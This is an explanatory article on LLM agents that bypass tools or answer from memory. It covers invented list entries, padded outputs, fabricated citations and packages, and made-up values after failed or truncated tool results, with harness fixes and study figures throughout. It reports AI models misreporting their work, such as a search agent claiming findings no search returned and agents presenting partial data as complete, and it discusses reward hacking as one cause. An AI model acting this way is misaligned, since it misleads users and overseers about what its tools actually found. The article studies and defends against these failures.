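The easiest repair is to change the parser. If a completion contains an action, the harness can run the action and discard everything the model wrote after it. Gurram similarly suggests rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action. Neither repair requires support from the model provider.

A stop sequence can prevent the model from writing an invented answer. OpenAI lets developers specify up to four on models that support them, and the returned text ends just before the first one the model produces. ReAct harnesses commonly use the word "Observation", so that the model stops where the tool result belongs. This prevents the model from making up its own observation, but not from going straight from the action to "Final Answer", as in the trace above. To prevent that, the harness needs a stop at the end of the action itself.

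Stop sequences can also fail without warning when a developer changes models. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that worked properly with Mixtral. Llama 3 models, however, kept generating past "Observation", probably because they split the text into tokens differently. The developers added a version of the prompt that used the word "Response" and made the harness choose the stop sequence for each model.

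Many newer models don't accept stop sequences. Microsoft lists the setting as unsupported for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 rejects it with an error. Another thread, *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*, concludes that OpenAI's Responses API has no such setting. OpenAI requires this API for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra. A harness can still cut the text after it arrives, but this wastes some output.

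Native function calling is the more thorough fix. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes a format in which a call comes back in its own block, separate from any text, and the response's stop reason is "tool_use". The harness usually ends the run only when a response contains no calls, so it still runs a call that follows some text, which reverses the priority in Gurram's parser.

It doesn't compel a model to call anything, and it depends on correct software underneath. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, where requests to the Kimi K2 model that should have produced tool calls ended as ordinary text. The prompt lacked a setting that makes the model begin a structured reply, so the model continued the conversation in plain text. Anyone looking only at the output would have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools.

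Software can also lose a request before the model is involved. In *Your Agent Is Hallucinating Answers Instead of Running Tools*, the developer obi-jam describes a chat bot with a "/status" command that was supposed to read live figures from a file. The code registered the command without its slash, so the bot found no match and passed the message to a language model as ordinary chat. The model invented figures, usernames and extra commands in exactly the format the real command would have used. This is a single anecdote from a small site, but obi-jam sensibly recommends that a bot return an error when it doesn't recognise a command, instead of passing the message to a language model.

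### Forcing a call

A developer can also take the choice away from the model. In terms of the previous section's formula, a forced call amounts to setting P(call) to 1. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that its software does this by writing the opening of the model's response, so that the model can only continue with a call. The main providers offer different settings:

| Provider | Model may answer directly | Must call some tool | Must call a particular tool |
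|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "auto" | "required" | A named function |
| Google | "AUTO" or "VALIDATED" | "ANY" | "ANY" with one permitted function |
| Anthropic, models that accept forced calls | "auto" | "any" | "tool" |
| Anthropic, newest models | "auto" | Error | Error |

Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the Google settings. "VALIDATED" guarantees that any call the model makes will have the right form, but the model can still answer in ordinary text instead of making a call.

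Anthropic's newest models no longer support forced tool calls. A request that forces a call returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to its *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends instead leaving the setting on "auto", naming the tool in the instruction, and turning on strict mode, which makes any call match the tool's declared format. Strict mode doesn't affect whether the model makes a call, so the developer has to rely on asking it to search, which Soni's results showed doesn't always work.

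The harness can make up for this. It can check whether a tool ran and send the reply back to the model if none did, much as Collie's program did with unsupported quotations. For a predictable request, such as a list of the 2025 grants, it can always run the query itself and put the results in the prompt before the model starts writing, so that retrieval doesn't depend on the model choosing to call the tool.

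Forcing a tool call, where that option is available, usually makes sense only on the first step. Google's "ANY" setting makes every response a function call, so a harness that left it on would never receive an answer. The harness has to switch back to "auto" once a result arrives.

A forced call guarantees a query, but the query may be useless. vLLM's *Tool Calling* promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". For example, the format for "query_grants" might require a whole number for the year, so 2024 and 2025 would both pass even if only one were the right year. Forcing a call may also make a poor query more likely on the Claude models that still allow it, because the response starts with the call and the model does no reasoning beforehand.

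Gurram's experiment replaced arguments in tool calls with wrong values that were still valid in form, such as Manchester in place of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the replacement raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call passed the format check, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong city or patient and repeat the call correctly.

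Forcing a call also does not control the answer that follows. The setting applies only to the response that contains the call, so the model writes freely again once the result is back. An agent forced to run "query_grants" for 2025 can receive all seven grants and still list ten from memory.

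## How a model writes a list from memory

In the trace from the previous section, the model began its answer by saying that the foundation had made ten grants. The word "ten" then became part of the input for every later token and made a tenth entry more likely, however many grants the model had learned about in training.

### One entry at a time

After each entry, the model either ends its answer or starts a new line with the next number. Once it has written "5.", in practice it has to add a recipient's name, because lists in training text rarely leave a numbered line blank.

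Suppose the model has learned four of the foundation's grants and has just written "5." to start a fifth item. It might give "River" a probability of 0.05, "North" 0.04 and "Community" 0.04, spread most of the rest over hundreds of other words that could begin a charity's name, and give only 0.001 to ending the answer. The model is then almost certain to write a name, even though no particular name is likely. Greedy decoding picks "River", the model continues with the likely completion "Valley Youth Centre", and it then adds an amount to match the list's format.

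*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examined how two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, internally produced lists of three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, the models' attention components copied information about the subject to the position where the next word would appear. Other components then raised the scores of all the candidate answers, including those already listed. In the last few layers, the models lowered the scores of the answers they had already given, so that a new answer had the highest score.

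The researchers analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. If the same process continues after the correct answers run out, the next entry will be the highest-scoring wrong candidate. This is an inference from their result, but it fits what models do on longer lists. Models often failed to give even three correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave three correct cities for 73 percent of countries but three correct songs for only 13 percent of artists, although strict title matching probably lowered the second figure.

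### When the known items run out

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately asked models for more list items than there were correct answers. They wrote 95 questions about well-known sets, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, none with more than 15 correct answers. Each prompt announced 25 items and ended with "1." for the model to continue. If a model filled all 25 places, at least ten items had to be wrong or repeated. The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

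The lists usually began with correct answers, moved on to invented ones, and then repeated earlier entries. This order appeared in every combination of model and dataset, far more consistently than chance would produce. Larger models and models with more training repeated themselves less and invented more. Picking tokens more randomly also led to fewer repeats and more inventions, but it produced fewer correct answers. A reader can spot a repeated entry immediately but has to look up an invented one, so a stronger model's errors can be harder to notice.

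The team also replaced the subjects of some questions with made-up names, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so any answer was false. The Pythia models never declined to answer. Models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15 percent of the places in their lists with made-up answers, and larger models filled more than 30 percent.

Even with the number 25 removed from the original prompts, larger Pythia models still averaged 6.2 invented entries per list, compared with 2.9 for smaller ones. Telling chat models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop made nearly all of them invent more entries. Llama 3 70B's chat version did tend to stop early, but about the same share of its entries were false as in the base version.

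### Asking for a number

More recent models also treat a requested number as a target. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents and asked them to extract items such as the requests in an email. In some runs, the required output format stated a minimum of three or five items. The software did not enforce the minimum, but when a document contained fewer items, stating it raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5 to 55.4 percent. Stating the minimum made no difference when the document contained enough items.

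These models had the source document, so most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off listed as a request. A model working from memory has no document to copy from and would have to invent the extra entries. Adding a line saying that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more items. Sending a short list back with an error message sharply increased the padding rate, from 10 to 69 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. A harness that automatically rejects short lists to prevent errors can therefore cause models to pad them.

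A required field can have the same effect as a required number. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a post with counts of its likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how the public had reacted. When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it correctly said in 98 percent of trials that it had no reactions to describe. When the format required it to choose a sentiment, it made one up in all 40 trials. In a second test, about untranscribed customer calls, it made up a customer sentiment in all 20 trials but invented complaints for a required list in only three.

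### How newer models do on lists

Tests of lists often use a score called F1, which falls both when a list contains false entries and when it leaves out true ones. If a list has *m* entries, *c* of them correct, and the true set has *n* members, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

The invented list of grants had ten entries, four of them correct, and the database held seven. The list's F1 was 8/17, or 47 percent. If the model had stopped after the four correct grants, its F1 would have been 8/11, or 73 percent.

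*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with three to ten correct items each, taken from Wikipedia tables. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37 percent. Reasoning improved accuracy for every model that offered it. All the models did worse on questions that also asked for details of each item, such as who received an award and whether they won. When the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, every model's score rose sharply. The models could organise a list well enough, so their main weakness was recalling its contents.

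Longer sets are difficult too. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to name every member of sets such as the 88 official constellations. The sets had 5 to 161 members, with a median of 12. Scores ranged from 5.3 percent for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 36.9 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2 percent, less than the older and much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

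A list can have a low F1 because it is short, even if every entry is accurate, so these scores don't measure how often models invent entries. They also don't show where in a list the errors fall, so the evidence that later entries are worse still comes from the older models that Ivgi and colleagues tested.

### The chance that a whole list is right

A modest error rate per entry can make a fully correct list unlikely. Let $p_i$ be the chance that entry *i* is correct. If the entries are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, then

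$$P(\text{all correct}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

The expected number of false entries is the sum of the individual chances of error, $(1-p_1) + (1-p_2) + \cdots + (1-p_k)$.

At 90 percent precision, a list of ten contains one false entry on average, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The table compares this with a list whose precision falls from 95 to 50 percent, in steps of five points, from the first entry to the last. These declining figures are hypothetical and illustrate the order that Ivgi and colleagues observed.

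| Entry | All correct so far, constant 90% | Precision of this entry, declining list | All correct so far, declining list | Expected false entries so far, declining list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 73% | 85% | 73% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 66% | 80% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 44% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 53% | 70% | 31% | 1.05 |
| 7 | 48% | 65% | 20% | 1.40 |
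| 8 | 43% | 60% | 12% | 1.80 |
| 9 | 39% | 55% | 7% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 3% | 2.75 |

After three entries, each list has a 73 percent chance of containing no errors, so a reader who checks only the top of a list can't tell the two cases apart. By the tenth entry, the declining list has a 3 percent chance of being fully correct. Checking the last three entries is more useful, because in the declining list they contain at least one error 84 percent of the time.

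The independence assumption is convenient, but it probably doesn't hold for real lists. Dependence between entries doesn't change the expected number of false entries, but it can greatly change the chance that a list is fully correct. Suppose a model has 99 percent precision on half of all topics and 81 percent on the other half. Its average precision is still 90 percent, but the chance that a list of ten is fully correct rises from 35 to 51 percent, because the errors cluster in the lists on unfamiliar topics. If all ten entries are always right or wrong together, the chance is 90 percent.

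The share of lists that are fully correct can also fall to zero. If a model has learned nine members of a set and always invents a tenth to reach a fixed target of ten, its precision is 90 percent, but every list it produces contains an error.

It's also hard to know what precision to put into the formula. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources confirmed 68.4 percent of the claims, contradicted about 1 percent, and could not settle the other 30.5 percent. The chance that ten independent claims are all true could therefore be anywhere from 2 percent, if every unsettled claim is false, to 90 percent, if every one is true. These were claims in articles rather than entries in lists, but lists of obscure items have the same problem,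 because a missing web page doesn't prove that an entry is false.

### Rare facts and the floor on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. The result is about base models, which have been pretrained (trained to predict a large body of text) but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. It is also limited to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts.

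The result depends on the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For *N* training examples, the base model's error rate satisfies, with at least 99 percent probability,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data overall. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

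Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 percent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 0.5 percentage points, and the third is 1.5 points. The model must then get at least 18 percent minus δ of birthday questions wrong.

The argument is about birthdays the model has never seen, rather than those it has seen once. It uses Alan Turing's estimate that if 20 percent of the examples in a sample appear only once, the next example has about a 20 percent chance of being something the sample didn't contain. A well-fitted base model will still answer many questions about unseen birthdays, because people in its training text usually state an answer, but it can only guess the date.

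The same reasoning applies fairly directly to lists. Many web pages might mention a foundation's largest grant, while a small one might appear only in an annual report, or nowhere online. The model is likely to produce the large grant first and guess at the small ones, which would explain a decline in precision down the list. The theorem itself covers questions with a single correct answer, so it fits "How much did the foundation give this charity?" better than "List every grant". It doesn't give an error rate for a whole list.

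The bound also weakens when there are few plausible answers. If grants came in only ten possible sizes, *E* would be 9 and the second term alone would subtract 22 points, more than the whole of a 20 percent floor. The model might still guess wrong, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a minimum error rate.

More importantly, the floor doesn't apply to every finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would fit ordinary text very badly. So the theorem explains where the errors come from, but not why later training fails to remove them.

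*The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves that a model with limited memory can also get facts wrong even when they were in its training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared 13 models and separated facts a model had failed to store from facts it had stored but failed to recall. Larger models had far fewer storage failures, but recall failures persisted even in the strongest ones. A grant may therefore be missing from a list even though the model would recognise it in another question.

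### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that survive later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be training them to guess. Having a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

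They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75 percent, a false entry loses three points. Scoring each entry in the declining list above this way gives an expected total of 2 points for a model that stops after four entries and −1 for one that writes all ten. If the test counted only correct entries, the expected totals would be 3.5 and 7.25.

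A false entry lowers F1, but adding an entry raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. After the four correct grants, F1 is 73 percent, so a fifth entry is worth adding if it has more than a 36 percent chance of being correct. A model trained to maximise F1 would therefore write some entries that are more likely false than true.

It is harder to establish whether grading causes models to invent things. Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea on invented references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions and open-weight models at different stages of training. Base models fabricated citations 4.8 percent of the time, while models with further training did so 56.7 percent of the time. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with further training but not in the base models.

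That fits the grading argument, but it fits a simpler explanation equally well, which is that training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations supplies some. This would also account for Barali and Paudel's padded lists, since a model following instructions will try to supply the number of items requested. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the results.

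### When the user supplies the false name

An invented entry can also come from the user's request. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open-weight models to write code using software packages that didn't exist. One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an installation command, sample code, options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered this request as if the package existed.

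Taken together, the models fabricated answers to 94 percent of requests for nonexistent npm packages, 87 percent of those for Rust packages and 63 percent of those for Python packages on the PyPI registry. The prompts supplied the false names, so these rates measure how often a model accepts a false name, not how often the packages it recommends are fake. The npm figure comes from only 12 prompts, and the study included no closed commercial models.

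The study is still relevant to lists because it shows how easily a model can produce details for a name already in the text, whether the user or the model wrote it. The fabrication rate was much lower, at 14 percent, for misspelled names of real packages. A misspelling closely resembles a name the model has seen many times, while a well-formed new name could easily belong to an obscure real package. The fabrication rate also fell with model size, but less for packages than for other impossible requests. Between the smallest and largest models, it fell from 84 to 32 percent on requests for mathematically or logically impossible programs, but only from 100 to 85 percent for npm and Rust packages. Checking the registry would catch these names immediately. Invented names are also a security risk, since an attacker can register one that models tend to produce and fill the package with malicious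 code.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used an AI chatbot to produce the list and had not checked it. The chatbot's invented titles appeared under the names of real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, with convincing plot summaries. The printed list doesn't show whether the chatbot had a search tool, so this is an example of invented list entries but not necessarily of tool bypass.

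## Answers from memory after a search has been made

A completed search in the trace shows that the agent received a result, but not that the answer came from it. The model may have settled on an answer beforehand and searched only to confirm it. The search may also have returned nothing useful, or only part of the data, with no sign of a problem.

Search reduces unsupported claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups, and required citations for factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge looked up the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 60.0 to 30.2 percent, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's fell from 53.8 to 38.2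 percent.

HalluHard's project page, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, reports that search reduced false references, but that matching the content to the cited source remained difficult, especially for PDF research papers. In one example, a response correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but said the test covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss this error.

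The rates with search available cover every claim checked, including any the model made without searching, so they mix tool bypass with failures after a search. To separate the two, researchers have to control what the search returns.

### Searching for a guess

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that should take a lot of browsing to find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) began by measuring how many of these questions models could answer without tools. Six models were each given four attempts at every question and told to guess when unsure. They answered between 20.4 and 44.5 percent of the questions correctly at least once. MiniMax M2.5, the highest scorer, reached 73.0 percent by the same measure when it could search, so it could answer well over half as many questions from memory as it could with the web.

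The researchers then traced the key information in every search query to its first appearance, using a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, each labelled as supporting the answer or not. In every model, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning that no document had yet mentioned. This share rose above 60 percent later in the runs. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

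If an agent searches for its guess and finds a page that supports it, the answer is grounded, but this method works badly for lists. An agent that searches the web for each grant recipient it remembers might confirm the four real grants and drop the false ones, which would improve the list. But it would never search for a recipient it hadn't thought of, so the other three grants would still be missing. A single query for all the foundation's 2025 grants would have found them.

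In another test, *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the answer. All six models scored lower than they had with no tools. The average fell from 26.1 to 6.2 percent, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent. The paper takes this as evidence that the models use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and that misleading documents draw them away from correct guesses when they find no confirmation.

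That is probably part of the explanation, but the instructions also differed. Without tools, the models were told to commit to their best guess, while with tools, most were asked for rigorous research across several sources. Some of the drop may come from models declining to give answers they couldn't support, which the scoring counts as failures. The paper argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. But a user who asked for a looked-up answer is misled if the agent does this without saying so.

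To rule out guessing, annotators in the last part of the study wrote 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources such as film databases, records of software vulnerabilities and earthquake catalogues, and the researchers excluded events that had made headlines worldwide. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0 percent (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2 percent (GPT-5.4), averaged over four attempts. The same models had scored between 51.4 and 77.3 percent on BrowseComp.

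The paper's summary reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops ranging from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. Harder questions don't seem to be the cause, since human searchers solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 percent of the new ones. A better explanation is that the agents' BrowseComp scores depended a good deal on memory, which helped less on the new questions. The agents can still search, since eight of the 11 models beat the human searchers on the new questions.

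### When the search finds nothing

A typical search engine returns its best-matching passages even when none of them answers the question, so the model gets the same kind of output whether or not the search worked. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when the tool instead reports that it found no answer.

The experiment ran each of 557 questions twice against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The index was complete in one run, and in the other the tool filtered out the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that contained it. A correct answer in the filtered run could therefore only come from memory, and the desired response was to abstain.

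With the ordinary search tool, every model often gave wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, and 65 percent of those answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then replaced the search results with one of five messages, without warning the models. The table gives the average abstention rate for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the unanswerable questions.

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
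|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages under a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code "NULL_RESULT" alone | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Most of the effect comes from removing the irrelevant passages. Replacing them with an empty list more than tripled the abstention rate, while keeping them and adding a warning had almost no effect. Adding an explanation and some advice helped further. With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 percent.

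These figures assume a tool that always knows when it has failed. Real detectors are much weaker. One based on the search engine's relevance scores caught 16 percent of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37 percent in the other, and raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate only to about 26 percent. A language model that judged the passages caught 61 and 71 percent, but it also withheld results on roughly three in ten questions that the index could answer. A database has an advantage here, because a query that matches no records normally returns an empty list. (The list may be empty because the agent asked for the wrong year, so it doesn't prove that the foundation made no grants.)

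### Where to put the instruction

The three models in the table above responded well to a refusal, but three others hardly changed. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results held no supporting evidence. The next table compares abstention rates on the unanswerable questions under the two approaches.

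| Model | Ordinary passages | Ordinary passages, instruction in system prompt | Refusal with explanation | Refusal with explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 5% |

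Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the study, mostly answered from memory after a refusal. They were right on 39 percent of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43 percent. The scoring matched exact text, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong. In both cases the trace would show a search, even though it contributed nothing to the answer.

The study didn't test why the models differ, but its figures suggest a reason. With the ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B was right from memory on only about 4 percent of the unanswerable questions, so without passages it had little basis for an answer. Opus 5.5 was right from memory on about 41 percent, so it could still answer many of them after a refusal. The standard prompt told models to reply "unknown" if they could not answer the question. That condition doesn't apply to a model that can answer from memory, even after a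 message about gaps in the index. The added instruction required evidence from the search, so an answer from memory was no longer enough.

The most detailed refusal included nearly the same rule, yet Sonnet and Opus followed it less often there than in the system prompt. Developers commonly train models to give text from tools less authority than the system prompt, because a web page or a file can contain instructions planted by an attacker. That training would also make a model less likely to follow advice inside a search result. Haiku 4.5, an older model, responded far better to advice in the tool result than in the system prompt. A developer who switches models may therefore need to move the instruction or put it in both places. Even with the better placement, Opus 5.5 abstained on only about a fifth of the questions.

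The Claude models also often put a suspected answer in the search query. As a result, the filter that removed leftover passages containing the answer acted on 27 to 36 percent of their searches, compared with 18 to 24 percent for the Qwen models.

Search-R1, the small model trained to use a search engine, failed in a different way. It searched more after a refusal but almost never abstained. In 72 percent of its wrong runs after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius, which is true in *Hamlet* but was not in any search result. This closely resembles fabricated tool use, except that the trace contains four genuine calls. Search-R1's training had rewarded only answers that matched the expected text, so it never rewarded "unknown".

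### Failures that look like successes

A tool can also fail while reporting success. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. They forced it to call the right tool and then made the result unusable. Because the accounts, patients and flights were invented, the model couldn't know the answers from training.

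The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates. Across 688 questions, 14.1 percent of its replies were misleading. Of these 97 replies, 96 gave a value that the result didn't support, and one declined to answer and gave a false reason. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool had reported the failure.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Misleading replies |
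|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | OK | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

The two highest rates probably overstate the harm. A reply counted as misleading even if it only passed on the unusable text as the answer, and a user who reads that the balance is "#Zx!!" will see that something is wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much worse, but the rates don't separate the two. The zero rate for reported errors is easier to interpret, because under the same instructions the model never gave an unsupported value when the result indicated that the call had failed.

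Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None included instructions for handling a tool failure. The prompt from one framework, CrewAI, produced misleading replies 24.7 percent of the time.

The researchers reduced the problem with a short addition to the prompt. They told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and briefly listed what counts as a failure. Misleading replies fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, only lowered the rate to 6.5 percent. The status line also cut the rate with CrewAI's prompt, from 28.3 to 6.1 percent, on subjects the researchers hadn't used to develop it.

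This fix is easy to add. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't measure how often the line would lead a model to reject good data. The line also depends on the model detecting the failure, which is much harder when the result contains real but incomplete data.

### How a partial result becomes a complete list

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server, and made selected tool calls fail. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3 percent ended in a fabricated answer.

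Agents fabricated most often when a result had some of its data missing or altered, doing so in 38.3 percent of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication, and most agents reported that they couldn't finish. DeepSeek-V4 was the most reliable agent overall, with a fabrication rate of 5.5 percent, but its rate rose to 27.2 percent when data was missing or altered.

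The 38.3 percent covers all 324 runs assigned the fault, including 17 in which the agent never made the targeted call and 84 in which the fault changed nothing. The rate was probably higher among the 223 runs that received damaged data, and could have been as high as 56 percent if all the fabrications occurred in those runs.

In one run, an agent reading a sales table received half the rows, added them up and reported a total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows the agent had, but its claim that those were all the rows was unsupported.

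The same thing can happen to the list of grants:

1. The agent queries the database for 2025, as it should. The database holds seven grants.
2. The tool returns the first four. It may have a page limit, or the harness may shorten long results to save space.
3. The result has a normal status and four well-formed rows. Nothing in it gives the full number.
4. The user asked for every grant, so the model writes "The foundation made four grants in 2025" and lists them.

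Every entry is grounded, so checking the entries against the tool result would find no errors, but no result supports the total of four. If the user had asked for ten grants, the model might also have filled the other six places from memory, and the trace would still show a successful query for the right year.

Truncation produced the fewest misleading replies of any unreported failure in the test by Sethi and colleagues, but the most fabrication in the one by Kaynar and colleagues. The results differ because the response in the first test broke off before the one value that the question asked for, which made the gap obvious. In the second, enough data usually remained to calculate a plausible answer. Lists are almost always like the second case, because a list with three entries missing has no obvious gap.

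Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result affected fabrication by changing only what the tool returned, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 percent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 percent, and a message denying access in 16.0 percent.

Agents usually accepted the data they received. In 91 percent of the runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated that call at most once. Written reasoning before each action helped somewhat; without it, the fabrication rate on partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent. An instruction never to make up data lowered the rate for faults overall, but on partial data it went from 38 to 40 percent. This may be because an agent that treats partial data as complete doesn't identify its answer as made up. Adding a second, stronger model to watch for errors lowered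 the rate only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. That model was designed to step in after an error appeared, and a shortened result usually doesn't produce one.

The most promising fix is for the tool to return a record count, such as "4 of 7 records", along with the rows. The model would then have the missing total, and the harness could fetch the remaining records automatically. Neither study tested a record count, but both found that agents behave much better when the tool's result makes the failure clear.

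### When memory is right and the search misleads

This doesn't mean that an agent should always prefer what it retrieves. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with and without tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. The tests included GPQA, which consists of very difficult science questions, and GAIA, which consists of practical tasks that often require looking things up.

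| Model, without extended reasoning | GPQA, no tools | GPQA, tools | GAIA, no tools | GAIA, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 39.9% | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5% | 47.0% | 9.1% | 20.6% |

Tools more than doubled both models' scores on GAIA but lowered them on GPQA. Żywot and colleagues attribute the drop to retrieved material overriding correct knowledge. The models had all three tools at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before acting, tools lowered its GPQA score only from 61.1 to 60.1 percent.

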